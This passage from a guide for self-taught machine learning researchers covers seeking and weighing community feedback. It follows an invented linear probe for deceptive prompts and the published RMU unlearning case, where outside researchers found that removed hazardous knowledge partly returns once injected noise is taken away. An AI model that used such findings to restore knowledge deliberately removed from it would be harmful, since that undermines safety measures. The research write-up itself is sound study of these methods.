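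GPT-NeoX-20B was so large that its weights were stored in pieces, and a program merged them into a single version. EleutherAI's announcement said that the model did worse on standard language benchmarks than a rival with only 13 billion parameters. The larger model did worse because the merging program had a bug. Anyone might have wondered about the result, but EleutherAI says that it discovered the bug itself. The numbers in its paper come from the unmerged model. A year later people were still asking why the model had been disappointing.

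A correction reaches fewer people than the original claim, so it is worth getting one person to run the code before announcing a surprising number to a whole server. The learner can ask, "Could one person run this and tell me if they get 94%? It takes about a minute." If several people offer, one can run the notebook, another can read the function that saves the activations, and a third can write 20 new prompts without looking at the old ones. The third person is the most likely to find a problem that the others would reproduce.

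### Two cases on the public record

Few chat discussions leave a public record of how a message changed a result, but one from EleutherAI's art channel in 2021 does. Members were making pictures with the help of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, and trying out words to improve the results. A member called jbuster noticed that "3d render" worked well and wrote that "unreal engine", the name of software for making video games, would "probably look great". The first picture made this way was "the angel of the sea", and the trick became one of the best-known discoveries in the channel. EleutherAI thinks the trick worked because CLIP had learned from images on the internet, where captions that mention Unreal Engine often belong to very polished pictures.

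The suggestion was likely to be tried because it was specific, took minutes to test, and reached a channel where everyone was already working on the same problem. But members judged the results by eye, and nobody kept a list of the phrases that made no difference. EleutherAI's retrospective naturally describes the guess that worked.

The other case involved proper measurements. A transformer needs a way to represent word order, and most models did this by adding numbers for each position to the word's vector. In a series of blog posts in Chinese in early 2021, Jianlin Su proposed rotating the vector instead. If the vector at position *m* is rotated by *mθ* and the one at position *n* by *nθ*, the angle between them changes by *(m − n)θ*. The model's comparison of the two words then depends on how far apart they are, not on where they are in the text.

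According to EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, published that April, many members first asked how Su's method differed from the sinusoidal method in the original transformer, which also uses sines and cosines. Short objections like this are typical. The answer was that the older method adds its numbers to each coordinate separately, while Su's multiplies and mixes the coordinates in pairs. Members then trained models that differed only in position method and compared their loss, a measure of prediction error, on text the models hadn't seen.

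| Position method | Loss, 125 million parameters | Loss, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions (as in GPT-3) | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| Learned relative positions (as in T5) | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

The two columns come from different codebases and datasets, so only the numbers within a column can be compared. Rotary embeddings had the lowest loss in both. The members gave one final loss for each method, with no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of a gap of 0.04 or 0.05 could be chance. Having the lowest loss in two separate codebases is stronger evidence, and they noted that few proposed transformer improvements carry over from one codebase to another. They also compared the new method with several others in smaller tests and found that it added 1–3% to running time once they had optimised the code.

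The post covers the tests but not the chat, so we can't tell who raised which doubt or who persuaded others to run which test. It does show what a community can add when some members already have working code for the problem. Within months of Su publishing the idea and a derivation, people he may never have met had added it to four codebases and measured it against the methods they were using. An independent learner can't count on that kind of attention, but can make a new method easier to test by writing it as a function that others can drop into their own code.

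### Keeping a research log in a channel

A learner who keeps a running log posts a few lines every two or three days in the same thread or channel, saying what they tried, what happened and what they'll do next. This gives people many small chances to comment, whereas a polished request gives them one, usually after the work is done.

An entry for the deception probe might read:

> **Day 9.** I trained the probe on 100, 200 and 500 prompts, and it scored 88%, 92% and 94%. The score is still rising, so I'm writing 300 more prompts. Layers 28 to 32 do worse than layer 14, which I didn't expect. Once I've added the new data, I'll try the held-out topic.

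Nobody has to review anything, but someone who knows language models can explain in one line that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next word. They might also suggest testing the held-out topic first, because 300 more prompts on the same topics would have the same weakness. That advice saves the learner two days of writing prompts, but it would have come too late if the learner had waited to post a finished write-up.

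The log also lets regulars get to know the work. Someone who has read six entries can understand the seventh without an explanation, and has seen how the learner deals with unexpected results. Failed experiments belong in the log too. An entry like "The probe is at chance on Spanish prompts" may be very useful to someone planning to train a probe on several languages.

Logs can go unread. McDougall's accountability group struggled partly because its members had no shared focus, so a log is more likely to be read in a channel about probes than in a general progress channel. The learner can check whether other people keep logs there, and ask a moderator if it's unclear where to post one. A single thread is enough on Discord, but free Slack workspaces hide old messages, so there the learner is better off keeping the original in their own document.

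It helps to keep entries to four or five lines, with at most one plot, and to post a short summary every couple of weeks for newcomers. A question that is holding up the work should go in the main channel with a link to the log, because people reading a log don't expect to be asked for anything. If a month goes by without a comment, the learner can move the log to another community or keep it privately. The entries will still be useful for writing up the work.

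## Deciding how much the replies are worth

A few days after posting, the learner may have four emoji, a three-word suggestion and a link, and must decide which should change the work. Fan-fiction writers who show drafts to strangers have a similar problem. *Feedback Exchange and Online Affinity* (2022), a study of their feedback exchanges, cites earlier findings that online feedback is often sparse, vague and poor, and examines how writers choose whose input to trust. Researchers have an advantage over fiction writers because they can check many comments with an experiment.

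### Sorting replies by what the learner can check

In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split conference reviews into single claims and labelled each by the kind of information that would settle it. For their checklist, they kept only the claims that someone could settle from the paper or its supplementary material. A learner can sort chat replies in much the same way.

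| Reply | What the learner can check it against | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| A link to earlier work | The linked paper | Read its method and main result, then compare the model, data and baseline |
| A named alternative explanation | An experiment for which the two explanations predict different results | Write down both predictions, then run it |
| A proposed test | The result of the test | Work out what each outcome would mean, then run it if it is cheap |
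| A bare opinion | Nothing yet | Ask one question that could turn it into a test |
| Praise | Nothing | Say thanks and leave the conclusions alone |

Suppose someone suggests that the probe has learned to recognise role-play, because all the deceptive prompts involve it. The learner can test this by writing 20 honest prompts that also involve role-play. If the probe classifies most of them as deceptive, the explanation is probably right.

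If the learner would make the same claim whatever the result of a proposed test, the test isn't worth an afternoon, however clever it is.

A bare opinion may imply an unstated test. If someone replies "I don't really buy this", the learner can ask, "What would you expect to see if the probe were only detecting vocabulary?" If the person says the probe would fail on paraphrases, the learner can test that.

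### Three replies to the probe post

Suppose the post about the probe, which scored 94% against 90% for word counts, gets three replies.

One reply is "Love this, such a clean plot!", followed by four fire emoji. People often react without reading much. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged a year of Reddit activity by 309 volunteers, who voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the content or the comments. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) covers more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links, and estimates that people shared about 75% of the links without clicking on them. Reddit and Facebook often show only a headline or preview, while Discord shows the message itself, so someone who reacts there has probably seen the two scores in it. But no number of emoji would show that anyone opened the notebook.

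Another reply, "try layer 0", is curt and gives no reason, but it proposes a test that answers the question in the post. Layer 0 usually means the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token (a word or piece of a word) before combining them. The learner saved the activations at the last token of each prompt, so one version of the test uses the layer 0 vector at that position, which holds information about that token only. If every prompt ends the same way, the probe should score about 50%, and a much higher score would mean that the endings give the answer away. The other version averages the layer 0 vectors over the whole prompt. This gives the probe roughly the same information as a word-count classifier, so if it scored 94%, layer 14 would be adding nothing.

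Some software also uses "layer 0" for the output of the model's first block, which may already be on the learner's plot. So it's worth asking, "Do you mean the embeddings, and at the last token or averaged?" The person can answer in ten seconds and will see that the learner is about to run the test.

The third reply is a link with the words "pretty similar to this". The learner needs to read enough to find out which model and prompts the researchers used, what they compared the probe with, and how they split the data. If they made the same claim and ran the same baseline, the learner has repeated a known result and should say so. If they had no word-count baseline, the learner's comparison is still new. If they published their prompts, running the probe on them is a better test than using any prompts the learner could write alone. The link doesn't show whether the learner's 94% is right,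 because the researchers may have made the same mistake.

### Judging people without relying on status

Your view of who replied can affect how much weight you give to what they wrote. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data from experiments in which people made an estimate, saw someone else's and could then revise their own. On average, they moved 32% of the way towards the advice when its source was described as weak, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the source was described as strong.

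Suppose the learner is 80% sure that the probe uses more than vocabulary, and a stranger's reply puts the probability at 40%. At the rates found in the experiments, the same message would lower the learner's confidence to about 67% if the stranger looked like a novice and about 61% if they looked like an expert. The experiments used numerical estimates, often of simple facts, so these percentages may not carry over to research criticism. A learner can still decide what to do about a reply before looking at the sender's profile.

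Status may be a poor guide even among specialists. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked 123 people at six workshops on subjects such as public health and weed ecology to rate one another's expertise and then answer factual questions. Participants agreed closely about who the experts were, even after hearing only one-minute introductions. But the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for highly rated people. Nearly all participants also had some relevant training, so the result doesn't justify treating specialists and passers-by alike.

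A better sign is whether the person addressed the claim that was made. The learner wrote that a probe separates two kinds of prompt slightly better than word counts do. "Four points on 300 prompts isn't much" responds to that claim, while "You can't catch a model lying with a linear probe" responds to a different one, whoever writes it.

The learner can also ask what result would change the person's mind. Someone who says "I'd believe it if it worked on prompts you didn't write" has thought about the evidence and given the learner a test to run. If the person can't name any result, they may still be right, but the learner has nothing to act on.

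A next step is to check whether the person has public work on the subject, such as a paper, a blog post or code for training probes. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test of 76 people on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Titles, employers and age made no clear difference to how well they did. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This is modest support for the check, and it concerns calibration rather than accuracy. An empty profile shows very little, since many competent people use a nickname.

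### What silence shows

Suppose nobody objects at all. Let *p* be the chance, before posting, that the work has a serious flaw, *n* the number of readers, and *d* the chance that each reader would spot the flaw and say so. If readers are independent and sound work never draws an objection, the chance of a serious flaw after silence is:

*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*)

The numerator is the chance that the work is flawed and every reader missed the flaw or kept quiet. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the work is sound.

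These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for these channels. Suppose half of 100 posts are seriously flawed, and ten people skim each post. If each reader has a 5% chance of spotting a flaw and mentioning it, nobody objects to the 50 sound posts or to about 30 of the flawed ones.

| Readers | Chance that each spots the flaw and says so | Chance of a serious flaw after silence |
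|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| Ten skimmers | 5% | 37% |
| One close reader | 70% | 23% |
| 24 skimmers | 5% | 23% |

A learner never knows *n*, and if the post scrolled away before anyone read it, the top row is the right one.

Skimmers who miss the same flaws are worth less than the table suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine language models made the same mistakes when judging answers. It uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes in a group, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between the members' errors. With *r* at 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. People's errors probably overlap less, but even with a made-up correlation of 0.2, ten skimmers count as 3.6, and the chance of a flaw after they all stay silent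 rises from 37% to about 45%. This is only a rough guide because the formula is for votes.

Readers who get their criticisms from chatbots may raise more of the same points. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) compared reviews of the same paper at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The overlap between two reviewers' criticisms rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than unflagged pairs, though overlap rose among the unflagged pairs too. The exact figures deserve some caution because a language model matched the reviewers' criticisms and AI systems wrote the paper's code and text. But if three people in a channel pasted the learner's post into the same chatbot, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion.

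Some flaws can't be seen from the message. If half of all serious flaws can only be found in the data or code, there is still a 44% chance of a serious flaw after ten skimmers find no problems, and a 33% chance after a thousand find none.

**False objections** also make silence weaker evidence that work is sound, because sound work sometimes draws objections too. Liu and colleagues had a language model check the concrete criticisms in reviews from NeurIPS 2021, and it judged that the paper itself clearly refuted 18.2% of them. Some of those criticisms may have been fair at the time, since the check used final versions, which could have been improved after review. Suppose each skimmer has a 3% chance of objecting to sound work. Ten silent skimmers then leave a 45% chance of a flaw. If they were as likely to object to sound work as to flawed work, the learner could infer nothing from their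 silence.

**Politeness** affects close readers' replies most, since they have the most criticism to withhold. In *Understanding Perceptions of the Postsimulation Debriefing Learning Environment in Paediatric Trainees*, doctors in Ireland said people giving feedback left errors uncorrected for fear of upsetting someone, though the doctors wanted more criticism themselves. One described seeing something terrible in an exercise and thinking "oh well I'll say something nice". A surgeon in Sweden, interviewed for *Feedback gap and strategies for handling criticism in early surgical career*, said people there keep their criticism to themselves unless a colleague asks for it.

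These colleagues had to keep working together, so strangers in a chat may be blunter, but they can also say nothing. If the close reader notices 70% of flaws but mentions only half of those, *d* falls to 35% and silence leaves a 39% chance of a flaw, slightly worse than silence from ten frank skimmers. Asking "What's the weakest part of this?" makes it easier for a polite reader to mention a flaw.

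### When replies conflict

Experienced reviewers often disagree. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that when two independent committees reviewed a tenth of the submissions to NeurIPS 2021, they disagreed about whether to accept 23% of those papers. So a learner who gets opposite advice from two sensible people hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

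When reviewers disagree, it helps to work out what they disagree about. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, found that human reviewers contradict each other most over the originality of the method, the clarity of the writing and the experiments. The learner can settle many disputes about experiments by running one. If two people disagree about whether the write-up is clear, the reply from the one who got lost is better evidence. No test can settle whether the idea is original enough, but a link to earlier work can narrow the disagreement.

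Suppose one person suggests holding out a whole topic, and another suggests trying a bigger model before anything else. Holding out a topic takes ten minutes with the saved activations, while a bigger model may take two days and cost money. The quicker test should go first, because if accuracy collapses on the new topic, there's no reason yet to pay for the bigger model.

The learner can also put both suggestions in the same thread and ask each person what they think of the other's. In all six workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, estimates became more accurate after people saw and discussed one another's answers. The group's average then did about as well as the highest-rated person in it, or better.

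### Confident regulars and local fashions

Newcomers find it hard to contradict a regular who answers everything with certainty. Burgman and colleagues found that people rated themselves less modestly as their status rose. They also point out that experts learn to judge well where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting. Someone who advises strangers in a chat may never hear how the advice turned out.

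The opposite mistake is to dismiss confident regulars because they're annoying. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen, then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence before answering again. Participants gave too much weight to their own judgement, even when the researchers had told them how accurate each adviser was. They did particularly badly with the better advisers. Instead of dismissing a confident regular, the learner can ask them for a prediction, such as "What score do you think it'll get on the held-out topic?", and compare it with the result.

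Praise seems to teach people what a community likes, but it isn't evidence of whether their result is right. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) found that after newcomers to Reddit received upvotes, they wrote posts more like the upvoted one. People who got upvotes also broke fewer community rules. But in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) found that approval didn't improve the quality of people's later comments on four news sites.

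Research communities also have favourite methods. If several members tell the learner to replace the linear probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, the learner can ask what it would reveal about this claim that the probe can't. Showing which features the probe relies on would be a good reason to switch, but popularity alone isn't, and the method may be out of favour by the time the project is finished.

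### One curt remark

A learner with no supervisor might abandon a sound project after a reply like "Probing is a dead end, I'd drop this." With the same illustrative values, one objection and nine silent skimmers raise the estimated chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 58%. That is a reason to look for the flaw, but not to abandon the work. After finding how often the two committees disagreed, Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that authors shouldn't be "excessively discouraged" by a rejection. Those rejections came from reviewers who were expected to read the paper, while someone replying in a chat may have only skimmed it.

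Bluntness alone is a bad reason to ignore a reply, as "try layer 0" shows. The learner can ask the critic what went wrong with earlier probes. If the critic says "They always fail on new topics", the learner can test their own probe on new topics. If the critic doesn't answer, the learner can record the remark as an opinion and carry on with the plan.

It's also better not to reply while angry. Cheng and colleagues compared commenters on news sites whose comments were of similar quality but received very different votes. Those who received negative votes went on to post more often, and their comments got worse. People who received no feedback were the most likely to leave. News commenters aren't researchers, but a learner who feels like quitting because nobody answered should remember that silence is weak evidence about the quality of their work.

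### Keeping a record

A spreadsheet with four columns is enough. The learner fills in the comment on the day it arrives and adds the rest after running the test. An empty "test run" cell next to a large change means that the learner changed the work because of somebody's tone or reputation. After ten or twenty rows, the record will also show whose suggestions have found real problems. For the invented probe it might look like this:

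| Comment | Test run | Result | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Love this, such a clean plot!" | None | – | None |
| "try layer 0" | Probe on the embeddings, at the last token and averaged over the prompt | 52% and 89% | Added both scores to the plot; kept the claim |
| "pretty similar to this" (link) | Compared the two methods | Same kind of probe, older model, no word-count baseline | Cited the paper; now describe the work as an extension of it |
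| "Probing is a dead end, I'd drop this" | Asked which result would change their mind | No answer after a week | None |

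## What a close reading finds that quick replies miss, and how to get one

After a week of replies to the invented deception-probe post, the learner has added two scores to a plot and cited an earlier paper, but nobody has opened the file of prompts. Suppose the person who wrote "try layer 0" now agrees to work through the write-up, the notebook and the data. After an hour and a half, they have found a mistake that changes the conclusion.

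### Which errors show at which depth

| Error | Where it shows | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing baseline | The message | There is only one score |
| Known result | The message | They remember the earlier paper |
| Overclaimed wording | The message | "Detects lies" goes beyond what the learner measured |
| Statistics that don't support the claim | The write-up | Ask how many comparisons the learner ran, and on how many independent examples |
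| Selected examples | The write-up and the data | Draw ten examples at random and compare them with the ones on show |
| Weak tuning of the baseline | The code | Count the settings the learner tried for each method |
| Bugs | The code | Run it on a case with a known answer |
| Leaks between training and test data | The data | Look for near-copies across the two sets |

The first three need only a well-informed reader and an honest message. The other five can sit behind a message that looks careful.

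Weak tuning of the word-count classifier is a good example. The learner may have tried 160 versions of the probe, with five settings for how closely it fits the training data at each of 32 layers, but only one version of the classifier. Trying ten versions of the classifier might have raised its score from 90% to 92%, halving the probe's lead. The message gives only the two final scores, so nobody in the channel can tell how many versions of each were tried.

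Statistics can mislead in a similar way. Two equally good classifiers would split 28 disagreements at least as unevenly as 20 to 8 about 4% of the time. But if the learner ran the comparison on five models and posted only the best one, the chance of getting at least one such split by luck is about 18%. Readers can see this if the write-up lists all five models.

Nanda recommends that a paper with selected examples also show some picked at random, and include random samples of the dataset in an appendix so that readers can spot-check it. He also recommends rewriting the key experiments by hand if an AI system wrote most of the code.

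Even formal reviewers rarely have the data or the analysis code, and they wouldn't have time to check them anyway, according to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on epidemiology. In its example, printing a test statistic as 1.70 instead of 1.07 is embarrassing but harmless, because nobody calculates anything further from it. The same slip in an estimate of how much a drug raises a risk could end up in a policy analysis. A close reader with one hour should therefore start with the numbers that other conclusions depend on. For the probe, those are the labels and the split between training and test data.

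### What the close reader found in the probe

The numbers in this example are still invented. The learner wrote 90 templates, 45 honest and 45 deceptive, and asked a chatbot for ten versions of each, which gave 900 prompts. In one deceptive template, the model had to sell something with a hidden fault and convince the buyer it was in perfect condition. Its ten paraphrases changed the item to a car, a boat, a laptop and so on, and varied the wording slightly. The learner's code divided the 900 prompts at random into 500 for training, 100 for choosing the layer and 300 for testing.

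The reader sorts the prompts alphabetically and sees runs of lines that begin almost identically. On average, five of the nine other versions of each test prompt are in the training set, and fewer than one test prompt in a thousand has none. The probe could get a high score by recognising the template, without learning anything about deception.

The learner had looked for leaks and missed this one. They had checked that no prompt was in both the training and test sets, but only searched for exact copies. The probe's accuracy had also fallen to 51% with shuffled labels, which seemed reassuring. But shuffling gave every prompt its own random label, so the ten versions of a template no longer had the same label, and recognising the template didn't help. The reader suggests giving all ten versions of a template the same random label. The probe then scores 86%, which it could only do by recognising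 templates.

The learner then splits the data by template, using 50 templates for training, 10 for choosing the layer and 30 for testing. Accuracy falls from 94% to 71%, and the word-count baseline falls from 90% to 68%.

The probe's remaining three-point lead amounts to 9 prompts out of 300, and those 300 prompts come from only 30 templates. A classifier that gets one version of a template right will usually get the others right, so the test contains closer to 30 independent cases than 300. The probe does better on 12 templates, the baseline does better on 10, and they tie on 8. That doesn't show that the probe is better, so the claim becomes "On templates it hasn't seen, the probe scores 71%, and I can't show that it beats counting words."

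A channel member could have caught this by asking how the prompts were written, as someone who has built a dataset with a chatbot might well do. But the post mentioned the 900 prompts and not the 90 templates, so readers had no reason to ask. Suggesting a held-out topic would have helped less, because every topic used the same templates, and a probe tested on cars could still recognise a template from boats.

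The mistake also changes what the learner should do next, because thirty new templates would add more information than 300 more versions of the old ones.

### The RMU case

Something similar has happened in published research. In the RMU case, the team that had invented the unlearning method found that a random vector did just as well, though Nanda doesn't mention who found this.

Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) wanted to remove from a language model the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and leave the rest intact. They wrote thousands of multiple-choice questions as a proxy for that knowledge and developed a training method called CUT. On hazardous texts, CUT pushed the model's activations in a direction meant to make it resemble a novice.

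They then ran more ablations, which are tests that remove or replace one part of a method to see whether it matters. They replaced the novice direction with a random vector of the same length, and the method worked as well as before. The benefit had come from making the activations larger. In their view, very large activations in an early layer are hard for the later layers to process. They renamed the simplified method RMU. It trains the model to minimise

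*L* = mean of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖² on hazardous text + *α* × mean of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² on ordinary text

Here *h*(*t*) is the model's activation at one layer for the token *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is what the original model would compute. The vector *u* is random and fixed during training, *c* sets how large the new activations should be, and *α* sets how strongly to protect ordinary text.

The scores were good. On the model Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Because the method worked, the scores could not have shown that the explanation was wrong, and somebody had to test the explanation separately.

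The first version came out in March 2024. The simplification followed on 23 April, according to the team's instructions for using the code (Ecosyste.ms hosts a copy). The paper lists more than 50 authors, though many of them presumably worked on the questions and not on the method.

A close reading also finds a steep drop in introductory virology and computer security that the general-knowledge average hides, which Li and colleagues point out themselves. One later version of the paper still describes CUT in its abstract and introduction, while its methods section describes RMU. The abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark* in the conference proceedings uses the newer name, RMU. Someone who read only the abstract describing CUT would come away with the explanation that Li and colleagues had dropped.

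The random vector is also less random than it sounds. Li and colleagues draw each of its entries between 0 and 1, so none is negative. The average product of two such entries is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so two long vectors made this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, which means they point in broadly the same direction. If the entries were equally likely to be positive or negative, the similarity would be about 0. This doesn't rescue the novice explanation, since the shared direction has nothing to do with novices, but it leaves open whether any direction at all would work. Someone who had read only the words "random vector" would probably miss this.

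Two outsiders, Andy and Bilal from the MATS programme's summer 2024 cohort, went further in a research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. In a few days, they found that much of RMU's effect comes from flooding the model with noise when a hazardous subject comes up. When they removed the noise, a significant part of the knowledge returned, but not all of it. Li and colleagues had trained linear probes on the altered models and found that they did only slightly better than guessing. The case is useful to learners who work with probes because it shows that a model may still hold information that a probe fails to find.

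Andy and Bilal thanked the team for publishing its code and models, which made the method much easier for curious people to study. One of the paper's authors thanked them in turn and explained that the team had mostly considered attackers who can only use a model through a company's interface. The team later pointed out that the paper had already reported, in an appendix, that further training could undo the unlearning.

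Researchers have kept working on the explanation. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue that RMU makes the model less confident about its next word, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* still used RMU as a baseline in 2026, because the team had tested its first explanation and published the correction.

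### How much close readers miss

Close readers miss a lot too. Medical researchers have measured this by planting errors in papers and sending the papers to reviewers. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to one paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment ten years later with reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials that had already passed review. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal asked 607 reviewers to take part, and they didn't know whose papers they were reading. Houghton (2022) gives the results in *Keep calm and carry on*. Each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, who found an average of 2.58 to 3.05 of the nine major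 errors and about one of the five minor ones. Training the reviewers made no significant difference.

The true figure may be somewhat higher. Houghton notes that some reviewers recommended rejection before listing every error, and that some may not have been familiar with randomised trials. All the reviewers were in the UK.

Some reviewers also found far more major errors than others, so who reads the work matters a great deal. If each reviewer had had the same 30% chance of finding each major error, the standard deviation of their totals would have been about 1.4 errors, but it was 1.8 to 1.9.

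Other studies found similar weaknesses. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes one in which 68% of the reviewers of a made-up manuscript didn't realise that its results didn't support its conclusions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* describes another in which reviewers noticed only a fifth of the reporting problems in a group of randomised trials.

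All of this evidence comes from medicine. The best-known evidence on machine learning conferences is the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees disagreed about 23% of papers. It measured how often the committees agreed, not how many errors they found. Two committees that never opened a paper's dataset could agree about the paper and both miss a data leak.

The medical reviewers had only the text, while the probe's reader also had the notebook and prompts. That should make bugs and leaks easier to find, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. The earlier estimate of how much a reader's silence should reassure you assumed that a close reader has a 70% chance of finding and mentioning a serious flaw. If that chance is 30%, there would still be a 41% chance of a flaw after one close reader said nothing, slightly higher than after ten skimmers said nothing.

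Skimmers can't see a data leak, however many of them there are, so a second close reader helps more than ten more skimmers. If each close reader independently has a 30% chance of finding a given error, two have a 51% chance between them and three have a 66% chance. Real readers tend to miss some of the same errors, but the learner can reduce the overlap by giving the second reader the corrected version and a different part of the work.

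Nobody seems to have planted errors in chat channel posts as an experiment, so we don't know what share of visible errors quick replies catch. It would be unfair for a learner to test this by posting deliberate mistakes, because the people answering are giving up their spare time.

### Why quick replies should come first

The big advantage of quick replies is that they can arrive while it's still easy to change course. If somebody had asked about the templates when the learner had written 100 prompts, the fix would have taken an afternoon. The close reading saved the learner from publishing a false claim, but by then the learner might have spent 60 hours on more versions, layer plots and a draft, and much of that work would need redoing.

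A quick reaction from the right person can catch errors that formal review missed. Cochrane, known for its careful summaries of medical evidence, once published a badly flawed review of health programmes on the internet. According to *Is Cybermedicine Killing You?*, specialists began to question it within days of the press release. Gunther Eysenbach, a journal editor, looked at the review on 16 October after a journalist contacted him, and said it seemed flawed. On 24 October another researcher, whose work the review cited, raised doubts on a mailing list, and Eysenbach warned readers of a different list the next day.

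The account appeared in Eysenbach's own journal, so he had some interest in how it came across. He was quick because he had read many of the studies in the review and had reviewed the subject several times himself. Most people in a chat channel won't have that background for any particular post, and a learner's message will get far less attention than the press coverage did.

Quick replies also save the close reader's time, because the learner can first fix any problems visible from the message. Someone who spends 90 minutes on a close reading shouldn't need the first 20 to discover that there is no baseline.

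Nanda divides a research project into four stages, and each suits a different kind of review.

| Stage | Use quick replies for | Use a close reading for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Earlier work, and warnings from people who have tried it | A plan that would take months or cost a lot of compute |
| Exploring | Bugs other people have met, and rival explanations | Nothing yet |
| Testing a hypothesis | Missing controls | The code and data, once the obvious controls are done |
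| Writing up | Whether the summary makes sense | The whole draft, before it goes on arXiv or into a job application |

Exploration is a poor time to ask for a close reading because the work moves too fast. Nanda thinks people at this stage should make a new plot every few minutes if their experiments are quick. A careful review that arrived a week later would probably cover a result the learner had already abandoned.

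The best time for a first close reading is while the learner is testing a hypothesis. By then they have a definite claim but haven't yet written ten pages that depend on it. In the probe example, a reader at this stage would have saved most of the 60 hours.

### From a chat reply to a close reader

**The learner should start with the person who gave a specific reply.** For the probe, that is whoever wrote "try layer 0". The reply may have sounded curt, but its writer understood the claim and thought of a test for it. The learner should report the result of that test in the thread before asking for more. Nanda advises people looking for mentors to approach researchers who will have time rather than the most famous ones, and the same applies to finding readers. A doctoral student who trained probes last year may be a better choice than the head of a lab.

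A short write-up with a few marked questions can help get a close reading. Two pages are enough for the claim, how the learner made the data, what they compared, the scores and what didn't work. Ten random prompts and a link to a notebook that runs in a minute cover most of the rest. The marked questions give reviewers some guidance on what to look for, which even journal reviewers often don't know. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers said there was a lack of guidance on how to review.

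But marked questions can also lead a reader away from the real problem. The learner was worried about the choice of layer and the size of the difference, and the mistake was in the prompts. At least one question should therefore send the reader to the raw data without suggesting what to find there. A message might read:

> Thanks again for the layer 0 suggestion. I've written everything up in two pages (link). Would you be willing to read all or part of it? With the notebook, it should take about an hour. I'd most like to know (1) whether I've given the word-count baseline a fair chance, (2) whether 300 test prompts are enough to support a four-point difference, and (3) what looks odd to you in the prompt file. I'd be glad to check a draft or some code for you in return. It's fine to say no.

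The learner should mark the same questions in the write-up, next to the paragraphs they concern. A reader with only 15 minutes can then answer one and stop.

**Beginners can offer a review in return.** Some useful checks take patience more than expertise. *The present and future of peer review* cites research on psychology journals in which 18% of statistical results were reported incorrectly, and in which inconsistent *p*-values affected the conclusion about one time in eight. A learner can compare every number in a draft with the output of the code, run the notebook on a fresh machine, and note each place where they got lost. Experienced researchers seldom have time to do this. The offer also makes it easier to ask again, since the other person doesn't feel that they are doing all the work.

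**Proposing a replication or a joint project** makes most sense after a useful first reading, when both people know what working together is like. The project should be small and have a defined end. In the probe example, the reader could write 30 new templates without looking at the old ones, and the learner could run the probe on them. That would be a better test than either could make alone, because the reader doesn't share the learner's habits of phrasing. They should agree beforehand on who will be an author, who will write the text, and what happens if one of them runs out of time.

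Learners can also check a result that someone in the community has published, and many authors will read a careful replication of their paper more closely than anything else a stranger could send. Andy and Bilal's note shows how little time this can take when the code and models are public, and it got them a reply from one of the paper's authors. However, they were in a mentoring programme and discussed the project with three other people, so a beginner working alone should allow weeks rather than days.

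Some people will say no or won't answer. One reminder after about a week is reasonable. After that, the learner can ask the next person on the list, or ask the same person for less, such as ten minutes with the data file.

The note on RMU has a short statement of who did what. Andy led the investigation, ran all the experiments and wrote the post, while Bilal suggested experiments and gave feedback. It also includes thanks to the three people who discussed the work. A learner can copy this format, but should ask people before naming them, because readers may take a name in the acknowledgements as approval of the whole paper. Thanking people for specific contributions avoids this. For example, "Sam pointed out that my training and test sets shared templates" credits Sam with the discovery without suggesting that Sam agrees with everything else.

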